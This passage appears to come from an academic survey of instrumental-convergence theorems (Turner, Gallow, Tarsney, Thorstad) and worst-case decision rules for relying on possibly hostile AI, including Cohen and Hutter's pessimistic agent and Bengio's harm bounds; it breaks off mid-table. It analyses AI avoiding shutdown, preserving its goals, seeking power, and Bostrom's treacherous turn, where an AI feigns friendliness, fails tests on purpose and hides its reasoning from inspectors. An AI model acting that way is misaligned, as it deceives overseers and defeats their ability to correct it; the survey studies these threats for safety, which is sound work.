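where *V*(*s*) is the value of the best policy that starts from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over the rewards that the observer considers possible. They subtract *R*(*s*) because power should reflect what an agent can still do, not what it already has. The factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If an agent in A can only go to B and stay there, A has a power of 1/2, which is the average reward in B. If the agent can choose between staying in B and staying in C, A has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the better of two rewards.

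"Most" has an exact meaning here. Take any reward function, or any set of beliefs about rewards, and consider all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states. State *s* has at least as much power as state *s*′ for most reward functions if the rearrangements that give *s* more power are at least as numerous as those that give *s*′ more power. Rearrangements that give both states equal power are not counted, so "most" need not mean a large majority of all rearrangements, or even more than half.

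The main theorem compares two states by the visit distributions an agent can reach from each. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available from *s*′ into one available from *s*, then *s* has at least as much power as *s*′ for most reward functions. A second theorem applies to the choice between actions. If two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, then going to the larger region is at least as likely to be the best choice for most reward functions.

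In one example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down for good. Each room has two states beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent cannot stay in the upper state for more than one step at a time. The agent is so patient that it cares only about its long-run average reward. If it gets 3 for being shut down, 2 in each of the left-hand states and 1 in each of the right-hand states, it shuts down. If these five rewards are shuffled, the 3 lands in the right-hand room in two-fifths of the arrangements, which makes the agent go right, and on shutdown in only one-fifth.

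If the five rewards are instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent goes right 47% of the time, goes left 29% of the time and shuts down 24% of the time. Assigning equal probability to the three actions would have given each 33%. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient agents with random rewards tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture that such agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but the theorems do not show this.

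### Random desires and a low bar

Gallow considers an agent called Sia, whose desires the observer knows nothing about. A desire function assigns a value to each world, which is a complete way history could go, including Sia's actions. Gallow calls Sia's desires randomly sampled if the observer expects the same value for every world, thinks each world's value is as likely to be above that expectation as below it by the same amount, and learns nothing about Sia's value for one world from its value for another.

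Gallow then counts an action as convergent if Sia has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* available actions. This is a low bar, because an action that Sia takes 2% of the time would meet it if there were a hundred to choose from. Even so, most of Bostrom's list doesn't meet it. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, so if the choice is between surviving and not surviving, the observer has only a 50% chance of predicting it correctly.

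With three or more actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. A gamble's expected utility is an average over several worlds, so it is rarely extreme, and beating several other actions usually takes an extreme value. Suppose Sia's values for worlds follow the same bell curve, and it can choose between one action with a certain result and two coin flips, each between two worlds of its own. The certain action is best with probability 37% and each coin flip with probability 32%. The certain action is also the most likely to be the worst of the three.

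Sia is also more likely to choose actions that leave it more choices later. For example, Sia might be offered ten prizes, one a day, and be able to either take the day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. If Sia cares only about which prize it gets, and the value it places on each is drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that it takes the first prize rather than waiting is one in ten.

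The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Sia may care about the change itself, so "*a* with the old desires" and "*a* with the new ones" are different worlds. If Sia keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two worlds instead of being limited to one. If the values it assigns to all three worlds come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires two times out of three.

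Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. If anything, becoming more intelligent would leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what it would choose afterwards. The option that leads to more choices can also be the one that risks death. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and face the same choice again if it survives. More of its possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia with randomly drawn goals will probably play.

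An agent can also be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do either. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either. Gallow also notes that an observer needs to know which decision Sia faces. There is a natural way to spread probability over desires, but no equally natural way to spread it over the situations an agent might be in.

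### Similar worlds

Critics of these results object most strongly to the independence condition, because real goals hardly ever satisfy it. Under this condition, an agent that loves one world is no more likely than any other agent to like a second world that differs from the first by one grain of sand.

Assuming that an agent values each outcome independently affects how much it seems to gain from technology or resources. Suppose an agent can either stay at home, where it can reach three spots a metre apart, or buy a car and reach three distant cities instead. With independent values, its favourite place is equally likely to be in either group, so it buys the car half the time. But if it values neighbouring spots about equally, home offers effectively one option and the car offers three, so it buys the car three times out of four. Technology can similarly increase the effect of each action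 without adding to the number of actions, and assuming independence would hide that advantage.

Assuming independence can also exaggerate convergence. If the nine later prizes in the waiting game are almost identical, Sia is effectively choosing between two prizes, and it waits only half the time.

The objection also affects how Gallow's two-action result applies to complete plans. Even if any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the best plans may begin by improving technology, because more plans begin that way. On Gallow's account, the bias towards actions that begin more plans would counteract the bias against leaving things to chance. Which bias is stronger depends on the details of the decision.

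### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goal with a probability distribution over utility functions. He requires the distribution to meet three conditions, which are weaker than assuming independence. It must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely. It must be regular, which means that it rules out no region of possible utility functions. And it must give probability zero to valuing every outcome equally, since a system like that has no goals. A random agent is one that maximises expected utility with a utility function drawn from such a distribution, and picks at random when its options are tied.

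The agent in this model moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of three or more possible outcomes. Each plan it could follow gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways and proves a proposition about each.

| Notion of power | When situation X gives more power than situation Y | Random agent choosing between X and Y |
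|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | More likely to choose X |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y does, and every small change to it in any direction | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes in Y | At least as likely to choose X |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes in Y | More likely to choose X |

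X is favoured when it contains Y, because anything the agent could want from Y is also available in X, and some utility functions rank one of the extra lotteries highest. Agents with other utility functions are indifferent and may pick Y. If Y also lies in the interior of X, every agent with a goal prefers X. Moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves on the best lottery in Y, and the resulting lottery is still available in X.

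Relabelling lets an observer compare situations that offer different options, but it weakens the conclusion. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra lottery only gives a higher chance of outcome 2 to agents that would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is still equally likely to go either way.

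With some idealisation, these notions recover several items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, so its options if it survives include the outcome of its death. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or computing power that helps with every goal gives an agent more power in the sense of interiority.

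Gallow warns that such results can be trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is worth having in the same sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that if option X has more power than option Y by interiority, any agent with a goal will accept some risk of an outcome it dislikes to get X. He concedes that real options can rarely be ranked this way, since most choices give up some possibilities to gain others.

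### Two options that no measure of power can rank

Tarsney proves that if the observer assumes only the three conditions, no measure of power can rank every pair of options and so predict every choice. His proof works for any number of outcomes, and with three outcomes it needs only simple arithmetic.

The agent has two ways to influence which of three outcomes occurs. "Remove" lets it eliminate one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. "Favour" lets it give one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent content with either of two outcomes values them at 1 and the third at 0. Removing the third gives it an expected utility of 1, while Favour gives it only 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5. An agent content with just one outcome values that one at 1 and the others at 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 with Remove and 3/5 with Favour.

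| Utilities of the three outcomes | Remove | Favour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 | Remove |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | Favour |

Agents between these extremes have utilities of 1, *m* and 0. Remove gives them an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/2 and Favour gives them (3 + *m*)/5, so they choose Remove when *m* is more than 1/3.

An observer who knows nothing about the goal cannot tell how often this happens. If each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent chooses Remove two times out of three. If the observer then cubes those draws, as one might convert the sides of van Fraassen's boxes to volumes, most utilities fall close to 0 and the agent chooses Remove only 43% of the time. Both distributions meet all three of Tarsney's conditions. Without more information, the observer therefore can't say which option is more likely, and any complete ranking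 by power will give the wrong prediction under one of the two distributions.

The difficulty shrinks as the agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney argues that near-absolute power will be nearly as attractive. Suppose the agent could give any outcome a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. Every agent would prefer this to Favour. An agent would prefer Remove only if its second choice were worth more than about 0.98, which happens about 2% of the time when utilities are evenly spread.

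Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about an agent with a good chance of taking almost complete control. It is much less informative about an agent with many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and rules out other things the agent might want, like a quiet life.

The result also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. Suppose there are many possible outcomes, with independent utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the agent does nothing, each outcome is equally likely, so its expected utility is about 0.5. If it tries to take control, it has a 10% chance of getting its favourite outcome, worth about 1, and otherwise gets one particular outcome, such as shutdown. It tries if it values shutdown at more than 0.44, so about 56% of random agents would try. But 50% of random agents value shutdown at more than 0.5 and would choose it over doing nothing even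 with no chance of taking control, so that chance changes the choice of only about 6%. The model is a poor guide to an agent that has reasons to fear failure. Tarsney therefore leaves open how likely an agent is to take a long shot at power, but notes that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be worrying enough.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Thorstad argues that for AI to be a catastrophic threat, many agents must seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A weaker tendency to seek power is not enough. Most people, for example, want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world.

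He objects that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't address whether an AI would want to take over. A proof that an AI would resist shutdown answers a sceptic who says people could simply switch it off, but it doesn't show that the AI would try to take over. The conjecture about gathering resources is meant to show that. One could support it by arguing that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and that people might use those resources to close options off. However, getting rid of people may also close options, because there would be fewer other agents to deal with. An agent could also value its options without valuing them above everything else.

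Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also compatible with kindness. An agent that wants to save the whales will try to be in a good position to save them. Tarsney notes that one agent can gain power without another losing it. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Gaining power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

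Control over an off switch is a contest of this kind, since the agent can secure its survival only if nobody else can switch it off. The shutdown result therefore implies some conflict between people and a random agent. How far the conflict would spread depends on how badly the agent's goals fit human ones. As Thorstad says, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity to bring that about. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to argue that the agent would place far too little weight on human control, or that it could achieve so much of something else that this outweighed the loss of that control.

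### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects to counting states. He changes the two-room example by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can do only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything available in either room. By the theorem about choice, going to Dreamland is then at least as likely to be best as entering a room, for most reward functions.

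Suppose Dreamland has 96 states and the two rooms have four between them, not counting their entrances, and the rewards are independent. The highest reward is then in Dreamland 96% of the time, and a patient agent goes there to collect it.

If this prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix, because engineers could offer every AI a Dreamland in place of an off switch. If it is wrong, presumably it's because a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but points out that it undermines the original argument. According to the theorem, agents would avoid shutdown because shutdown was one state and the rooms had several. But if Dreamland's 96 kinds of sheep-counting amount to one state, an observer can't learn much by counting states.

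The same problem arises with paperclips in 50 colours and with the independence condition. One reply is to weight outcomes by how different they are. This would deal with the Dreamland case and could still leave a bias against shutdown, because the things a running agent could do in the world differ in more ways than sheep do. But the observer would then need to know which differences the agent cares about, which is part of what the observer was assumed not to know.

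Another reply, Tarsney's inclusion, compares options without relabelling anything. If an agent could count sheep just as well in the outside world, staying there includes everything in Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep there are. Survival beats shutdown for the same reason. But inclusion implies only that a random agent is more likely to choose survival, and the difference may be tiny. If 98% of agents were indifferent and chose at random, while the other 2% wanted to survive, 51% would choose survival.

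### What rearranged goals say about a real agent

Suppose an agent's values favour shutdown. Most rearrangements of those values would favour something else, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad thinks the theorems are relevant only if the agent could easily have had the rearranged values, and he doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it is not just luck that he isn't one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most rearrangements would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to have become one. Similarly, an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training might reliably prefer shutdown to harming people.

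Tarsney could accept nearly all of this. He says explicitly that he has not argued that the goals of future AI systems will be random or anything close to it. His theorems describe what follows from ignorance, and an observer who knows how an agent was trained is no longer ignorant in the relevant sense. For example, to a completely ignorant observer, an agent is no more likely to dislike seeking power in itself than to like it, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out if the observer knew that developers had trained the agent to dislike it.

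The objection is weaker as a reason for confidence. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to learn enough about morality to see that it should shut down rather than disempower humanity. He reports that when he asked GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave the right moral reasons. But an agent can know what is right without caring about it, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows, and a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of how an agent will act. Records of how AI systems have behaved when someone tried to stop them are better evidence.

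### Would an agent protect its goals?

Goal preservation has done best in these results of all the items on Bostrom's list, but it also faces a more basic objection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal stops pursuing it only once it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

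The LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* centers on the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to Southan and colleagues, she can leave the button alone without being irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer cares about the wall on the second. A critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knowingly chooses something that will prevent it.

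Another commenter traces the disagreement to two ways of judging the future. An agent can score every future day by the goal it has today, or score each day by the goal it will have on that day. If Marian scores by her present goal, pressing the button leads to a blue wall and not pressing it leads to failure. If she scores each day by that day's goal, an unpainted wall on the second day is no failure, because she won't want it painted by then. The commenter adds that an agent maximising the second kind of score would want to give itself very easy goals. One of the paper's authors answers that the argument is not that agents will change their goals, only that they wouldn't be irrational if they did. The author also grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons.

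The models of Gallow and Tarsney use the first kind of score. Their agents rank whole histories or final outcomes by their present desires, so they care now about what happens after those desires change. Modelling an agent this way already makes goal preservation likely. If a real agent's goals are more like passing appetites, it may not try to preserve them, just as someone who wants cake tonight might not mind losing the taste for it tomorrow. An observer can't tell from the agent's intelligence which kind of goal it has.

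## Planning for the worst case

An observer may have to decide whether to rely on an agent before finding out what it wants. If there is a real chance that the agent is hostile, the observer can treat it as hostile without believing that it is, just as cryptographers plan for eavesdroppers they don't expect.

An observer can plan for an agent to be hostile without believing that it is. Someone who believes the agent is hostile should predict sabotage and bet on it, but someone who is only being careful might refuse to rely on the agent and still bet at even odds that it is harmless.

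### The rule with and without probabilities

The worst-case rule is usually credited to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it in the 1940s. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for how good the result is if the observer takes action *a* and the world is in state *s*. The observer should choose the action that achieves

max over *a* of [ min over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*) ].

This rule uses no probabilities, so the observer has to treat a one-in-a-billion disaster like a likely one. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a version for an observer who has some idea of the probabilities but can't settle on one prior. The observer keeps a set of priors *C*, works out the expected utility of each action under every prior in the set, and judges the action by the lowest:

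max over *a* of [ min over *p* in *C* of Σ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*) ].

If *C* contains a single prior, this is ordinary expected utility. If *C* contains every possible prior, it is Wald's rule, because one of those priors puts all its weight on the worst state.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their version from conditions on preferences. The usual theory of expected utility requires that if someone prefers one option to another, they still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third option. A careful person might break this condition when betting on Keynes's urn, which holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls. A bet that pays 10 on white has a worst expectation of 0, since there may be no white balls, and so does a bet that pays 10 on black. But tossing a coin to decide which bet to take gives an even chance of 10 whatever the urn contains, because the two bets offset each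 other. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore apply the condition only to mixtures with an option that has the same value in every state, since such an option can't offset anything. They also assume that people don't mind mixing two equally good options. With some more technical conditions, this implies that a person chooses as if they had a set of priors and judged each option by its lowest expectation.

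The theorem shows that someone's choices reveal which set they are using. It gives no advice about which priors belong in the set.

### Opponents and strangers

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose an opponent hides a coin in one hand and the observer wins by guessing which. If the opponent is clever enough to predict the guess, the observer will lose every time. By tossing a second coin to choose the guess, the observer can win half the time on average, however clever the opponent is. (This assumes that the opponent can't predict the second coin as well.)

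John von Neumann proved that in any finite zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee by randomising in this way equals the least the other can hold them to. The observer therefore can't do better than the worst-case rule against a perfect opponent. The rule is useful against a superior agent because the observer doesn't have to model it. The observer should also expect the worst case, since that is what the opponent wants.

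If the agent's aims are unknown, the guarantee still holds, but the observer may be giving up a lot to get it. Suppose the agent doesn't care who wins and puts the coin in its right hand 90% of the time out of habit. Guessing at random still wins half the time, but always choosing the right hand would win 90% of the time. Similarly, an agent that wants paperclips may harm people to get them, but it has no reason to seek the outcome people would like least.

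### Where the set of priors ends

Suppose that relying on an agent gains the observer 10 if the agent is benign and loses 100 if it is hostile, while declining gives 0 either way. If *p* is the chance of hostility, the expected value of relying is

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Relying therefore pays if *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%. An observer with a set of priors uses the highest value of *p* in the set:

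| Admissible chances of hostility | Worst expectation from relying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | −100 | Decline |
| 0 to 10% | −1 | Decline |
| 0 to 5% | 4.5 | Rely |

In this decision, an observer who allows any prior probability of hostility from 0 to 5% acts exactly like one whose only prior is 5%. Under this rule, the observer still has to judge how likely hostility is, because someone has to set the top of the range.

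Wald's version also depends on which states the observer lists. Suppose −100 stands for losing everything, and the observer adds a state, however unlikely, in which only a benign agent's help could stop a deadly epidemic. Declining could then lose everything too, so the rule no longer favours either option.

### Reasons to expect the worst case

The worst case deserves attention partly because a capable agent may find cases that the observer overlooked. Suppose the observer tests plans for harm, and a harmful plan chosen without regard to the test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. A hostile agent that can try 50,000 independent harmful plans on a copy of the test has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that passes. The agent need not be hostile, as Belrose and Pope's example of the hospital planner shows.

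Another reason is that a deceptive agent, such as one of Carlsmith's schemers, will behave well while people are watching. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn. Such an AI would act friendly until people could no longer stop it. It might fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. Bostrom also imagines an AI that lets its makers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals.

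Inspecting the AI's internal workings might not help, because an AI that suspected it was being inspected could disguise its reasoning. Bostrom thinks there may be a brief period after an AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides the thought, but he warns that it could hide it quickly.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds a close parallel in the philosophy of religion. A well-known argument against the existence of God starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would have prevented it unless some greater good required it. Sceptical theists reply that people know very little about which goods are possible and what they require, so they can't infer that suffering is pointless just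 because it looks pointless.

Similarly, if a treacherous turn is possible, observers can't infer that an AI has good aims from its apparently good behaviour. In both cases, people who believe in a very powerful mind answer an objection by pointing out how little humans understand of what it might be doing.

Critics of sceptical theism argue that it leads to paralysis. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help, but a sceptical theist has to allow that the suffering may serve some greater good, and so seems to have no grounds for deciding whether to help. Danaher suspects that accepting the possibility of a treacherous turn creates a similar problem. If an AI can hide its abilities, one already in use may be doing so, and he asks whether we should now suspect Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

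Danaher thinks this could count either against Bostrom or in his favour. Perhaps the suspicion is absurd, and people should go on trusting careful tests, which have worked reasonably well so far. On this view, Bostrom is repeating David Hume's point that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume may be right, but nobody lives as if the next sunrise were in doubt. If the suspicion is reasonable, however, Bostrom isn't worried enough. People should then stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already turned against them. The benefits of AI shouldn't reassure them, because nobody could tell whether those benefits were part of a system's longer plan.

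Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions. He asks how likely a possibility must be before it should affect what people do, which is much the same as asking which priors to admit. He doesn't read Bostrom as worrying about infinitesimal chances, and suggests that a risk of 5% or 10% might be enough when the stakes are so high. In the example above, an observer would rely on the agent at 5% but not at 10%.

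### Is good behaviour worthless as evidence?

The comparison with Hume seems weak. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction from experience and gives no particular reason to expect the sun to stop rising. The treacherous turn depends on a specific mechanism, in which the agent gains by behaving well now and badly later. People already allow for this incentive in one another. An employer learns less from a new employee's behaviour during a trial period than from the same behaviour afterwards, and can recognise this without doubting induction in general.

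The suspicion is also plausible only to the extent that the agent could carry out such a plan. Suspecting Watson was absurd because it could not have planned anything of the kind. The suspicion is more plausible for a model that can tell when people are testing it, as some now can.

Even then, good behaviour isn't worthless as evidence. Suppose an observer thinks an agent is 80% likely to be benign, 10% likely to be hostile and careless, and 10% likely to be hostile and strategic. A careless agent fails each test half the time, while the others always pass. After ten passes, the observer can almost rule out carelessness, and the chance of hostility has fallen from 20% to

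0.10 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 11%.

More tests of the same kind will not lower the chance of hostility much further. If the observer had started with 15% for the careless kind and 5% for the strategic kind, that chance would have fallen to about 6%, which is low enough to rely on the agent in the earlier example. Testing helped in both cases, but whether it helped enough depends on the observer's initial estimate of how likely a strategic agent was, which the tests can't correct.

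An observer who admits every prior can't learn even this much. One of those priors assigns probability 1 to the agent being hostile and strategic, and no number of passed tests lowers it, so the worst expected value of relying on the agent is still −100. Danaher's objection is therefore correct about observers who admit every prior, but an observer can accept that treacherous turns are possible without admitting every prior.

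Paralysis is also less of a threat to an observer who can safely decline to rely on the AI. A sceptical theist in the woods has no safe option, because helping and walking away could both turn out terribly. In the example, declining has a known result, so an observer who follows the worst-case rule will decline. If declining could also be disastrous, as in the epidemic case, the observer is in the same position as the sceptical theist.

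Danaher thinks another difference between God and an AI supports more scepticism about the AI. If God made everything, then everything people experience is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas testers see an AI only in a few artificial situations. Evidence from the AI's behaviour is limited in this way, but people can also examine how they trained it, and nobody has that kind of evidence about God.

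### Leaving out the least plausible hypotheses

An observer can limit the worst-case rule by applying it only to hypotheses that are plausible enough. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an artificial agent that treats its environment this way. The agent is in the observer's position because its environment could contain a superior agent.

At each step, this pessimistic agent ranks its models of the world from most to least probable, given what it has seen. It takes models from the top of the list until they cover more than a share β of its total belief, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. Suppose it gives a probability of 96% to a model in which another agent is benign and 4% to one in which that agent is hostile, with the same gains and losses as before. If β is 0.95, the first model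 is enough on its own, so the pessimistic agent relies on the other agent. If β is 0.97, it has to include both models, so it declines, although relying on the other agent has an expected value of 5.6. The cut-off doesn't depend on the stakes, so with β at 0.95 the pessimistic agent would still rely on the other agent even if hostility would mean a loss of 10,000.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given kind of event. Take some event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Among the agent's models is a gloomy copy of the true one, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. As long as the event hasn't happened, both models fit the evidence equally well, so the gloomy one keeps a fixed fraction *c* of the true one's probability. If β is high enough,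 the agent includes the gloomy model in its worst case and therefore avoids the event. The chance that it ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true model. The agent's designers don't need to describe the catastrophe or even think of it.

Like the treacherous turn, the gloomy model agrees with everything observed so far and then goes wrong, so good experience can't count against it. Cohen and Hutter make the agent cautious enough to take this model seriously, which can require extreme caution. If *c* is 1/1,000 and *w* is 1/100, keeping the chance of a given catastrophe below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. The theorem also covers unprecedented good events, such as curing a disease for the first time.

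An agent this cautious would hardly ever try anything new, so it can ask a mentor, such as a human expert, to choose for it when the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent asks less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The agent may still choose differently from the mentor. If the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the long run, and nobody could carry out the calculations for a rich set of models.

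### Bounds on the chance of harm

The observer could use the worst case to estimate how dangerous a single action is, rather than to plan. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The member with the correct theory could be outvoted on whether an action is dangerous. But the committee's highest estimate of the danger can't be lower than the correct one, so an action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks it is.

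Real theories aren't equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues drop the least plausible. They rank theories by their probability given the evidence and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Probability | Share of running total | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
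| B | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

Averaging over all four gives a 3.6% chance of harm. If α is 5%, the observer keeps A, B and C, and the bound is 20%. Lowering α to 1% adds D and raises the bound to 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this bound if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 1% and the observer wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05%. Almost any theory with some support then counts, so the bound may be far too high.

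The team tested this on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward that was too high caused an explosion, which represents situations where profit conflicts with safety. A filter blocked any option whose bound on the chance of an explosion was above some limit. Over 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps, a very low α prevented most explosions by blocking almost everything, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the filter blocked few options and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed about as well as a filter that used the ordinary average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The proof therefore gives an observer a way to be safe by giving up much of the reward, but the experiment doesn't show that the method beats averaging when the loss of reward is moderate.

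The method also applies to an agent that tampers with the evidence. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when someone records that harm has occurred. The two agree as long as the records are accurate, so the observer will probably keep both if α is small enough. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the observer can block the first attempt.

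### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Both of these methods assume that the true theory is among those the observer considers. This is hard to defend when the environment contains a superior agent, because the observer can't hold a complete theory of it. Leaving out the true theory can cause lasting errors, as an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows. A sequence consists of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, but the observer believes that it comes from tossing a biased coin. At the end of each run, the observer gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. Because each run is twice as long as the one before, the observer keeps making this mistake however much evidence it gathers.

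Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, "every second toss is heads" leaves the other tosses open, so the observer represents it as the set of all probability distributions that fit it. The observer assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open but can still learn which hypotheses are true. If the evidence supports a hypothesis under which an agent can do only limited damage, the observer can rely on that limit.

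The same introduction describes a bet against the predictor Omega. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega picks one to ask Bob, who wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. Bob assumes that his chance is 1/2 whichever question he gets, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, and Omega, who can predict his answers, asks one he will get wrong whenever there is one. His real expectation is

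1.10 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, uses a set of priors that includes every way Omega might pick the question. Every way of betting has a negative expected payoff in the worst case, so she declines to bet. Bob could also have avoided the loss with a single prior if he had suspected that Omega's choice depended on his answers, but Ingrid doesn't need to guess how Omega chooses.

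Learning from evidence is more complicated with sets of priors. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives an example in which someone sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". They don't know which of two environments they are in. The first pays 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands tails, they get 0.5 whatever they say, and if it lands heads, they get 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the plan with the best worst case is always to say "tails", which has an expected value of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Naming the side that came up has an expected value of 1 in the first but 0.25 in the second.

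Suppose the coin lands heads. If the person ignores the other branch, both answers have a worst case of 0, and they have no reason to stick to the plan. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they should keep counting what they would have earned, on average, from tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. The worst-case values are then 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", as they were before the toss.

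### The price of caution

For years, infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent based on it, for very simple problems. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two options, one of which gave a reward of 1 more often than the other. In "risky" worlds, the better option also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. Unlike the ordinary Bayesian agents, the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. Regret is how much less reward an agent got than someone who knew everything about the world could have expected to get.

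| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
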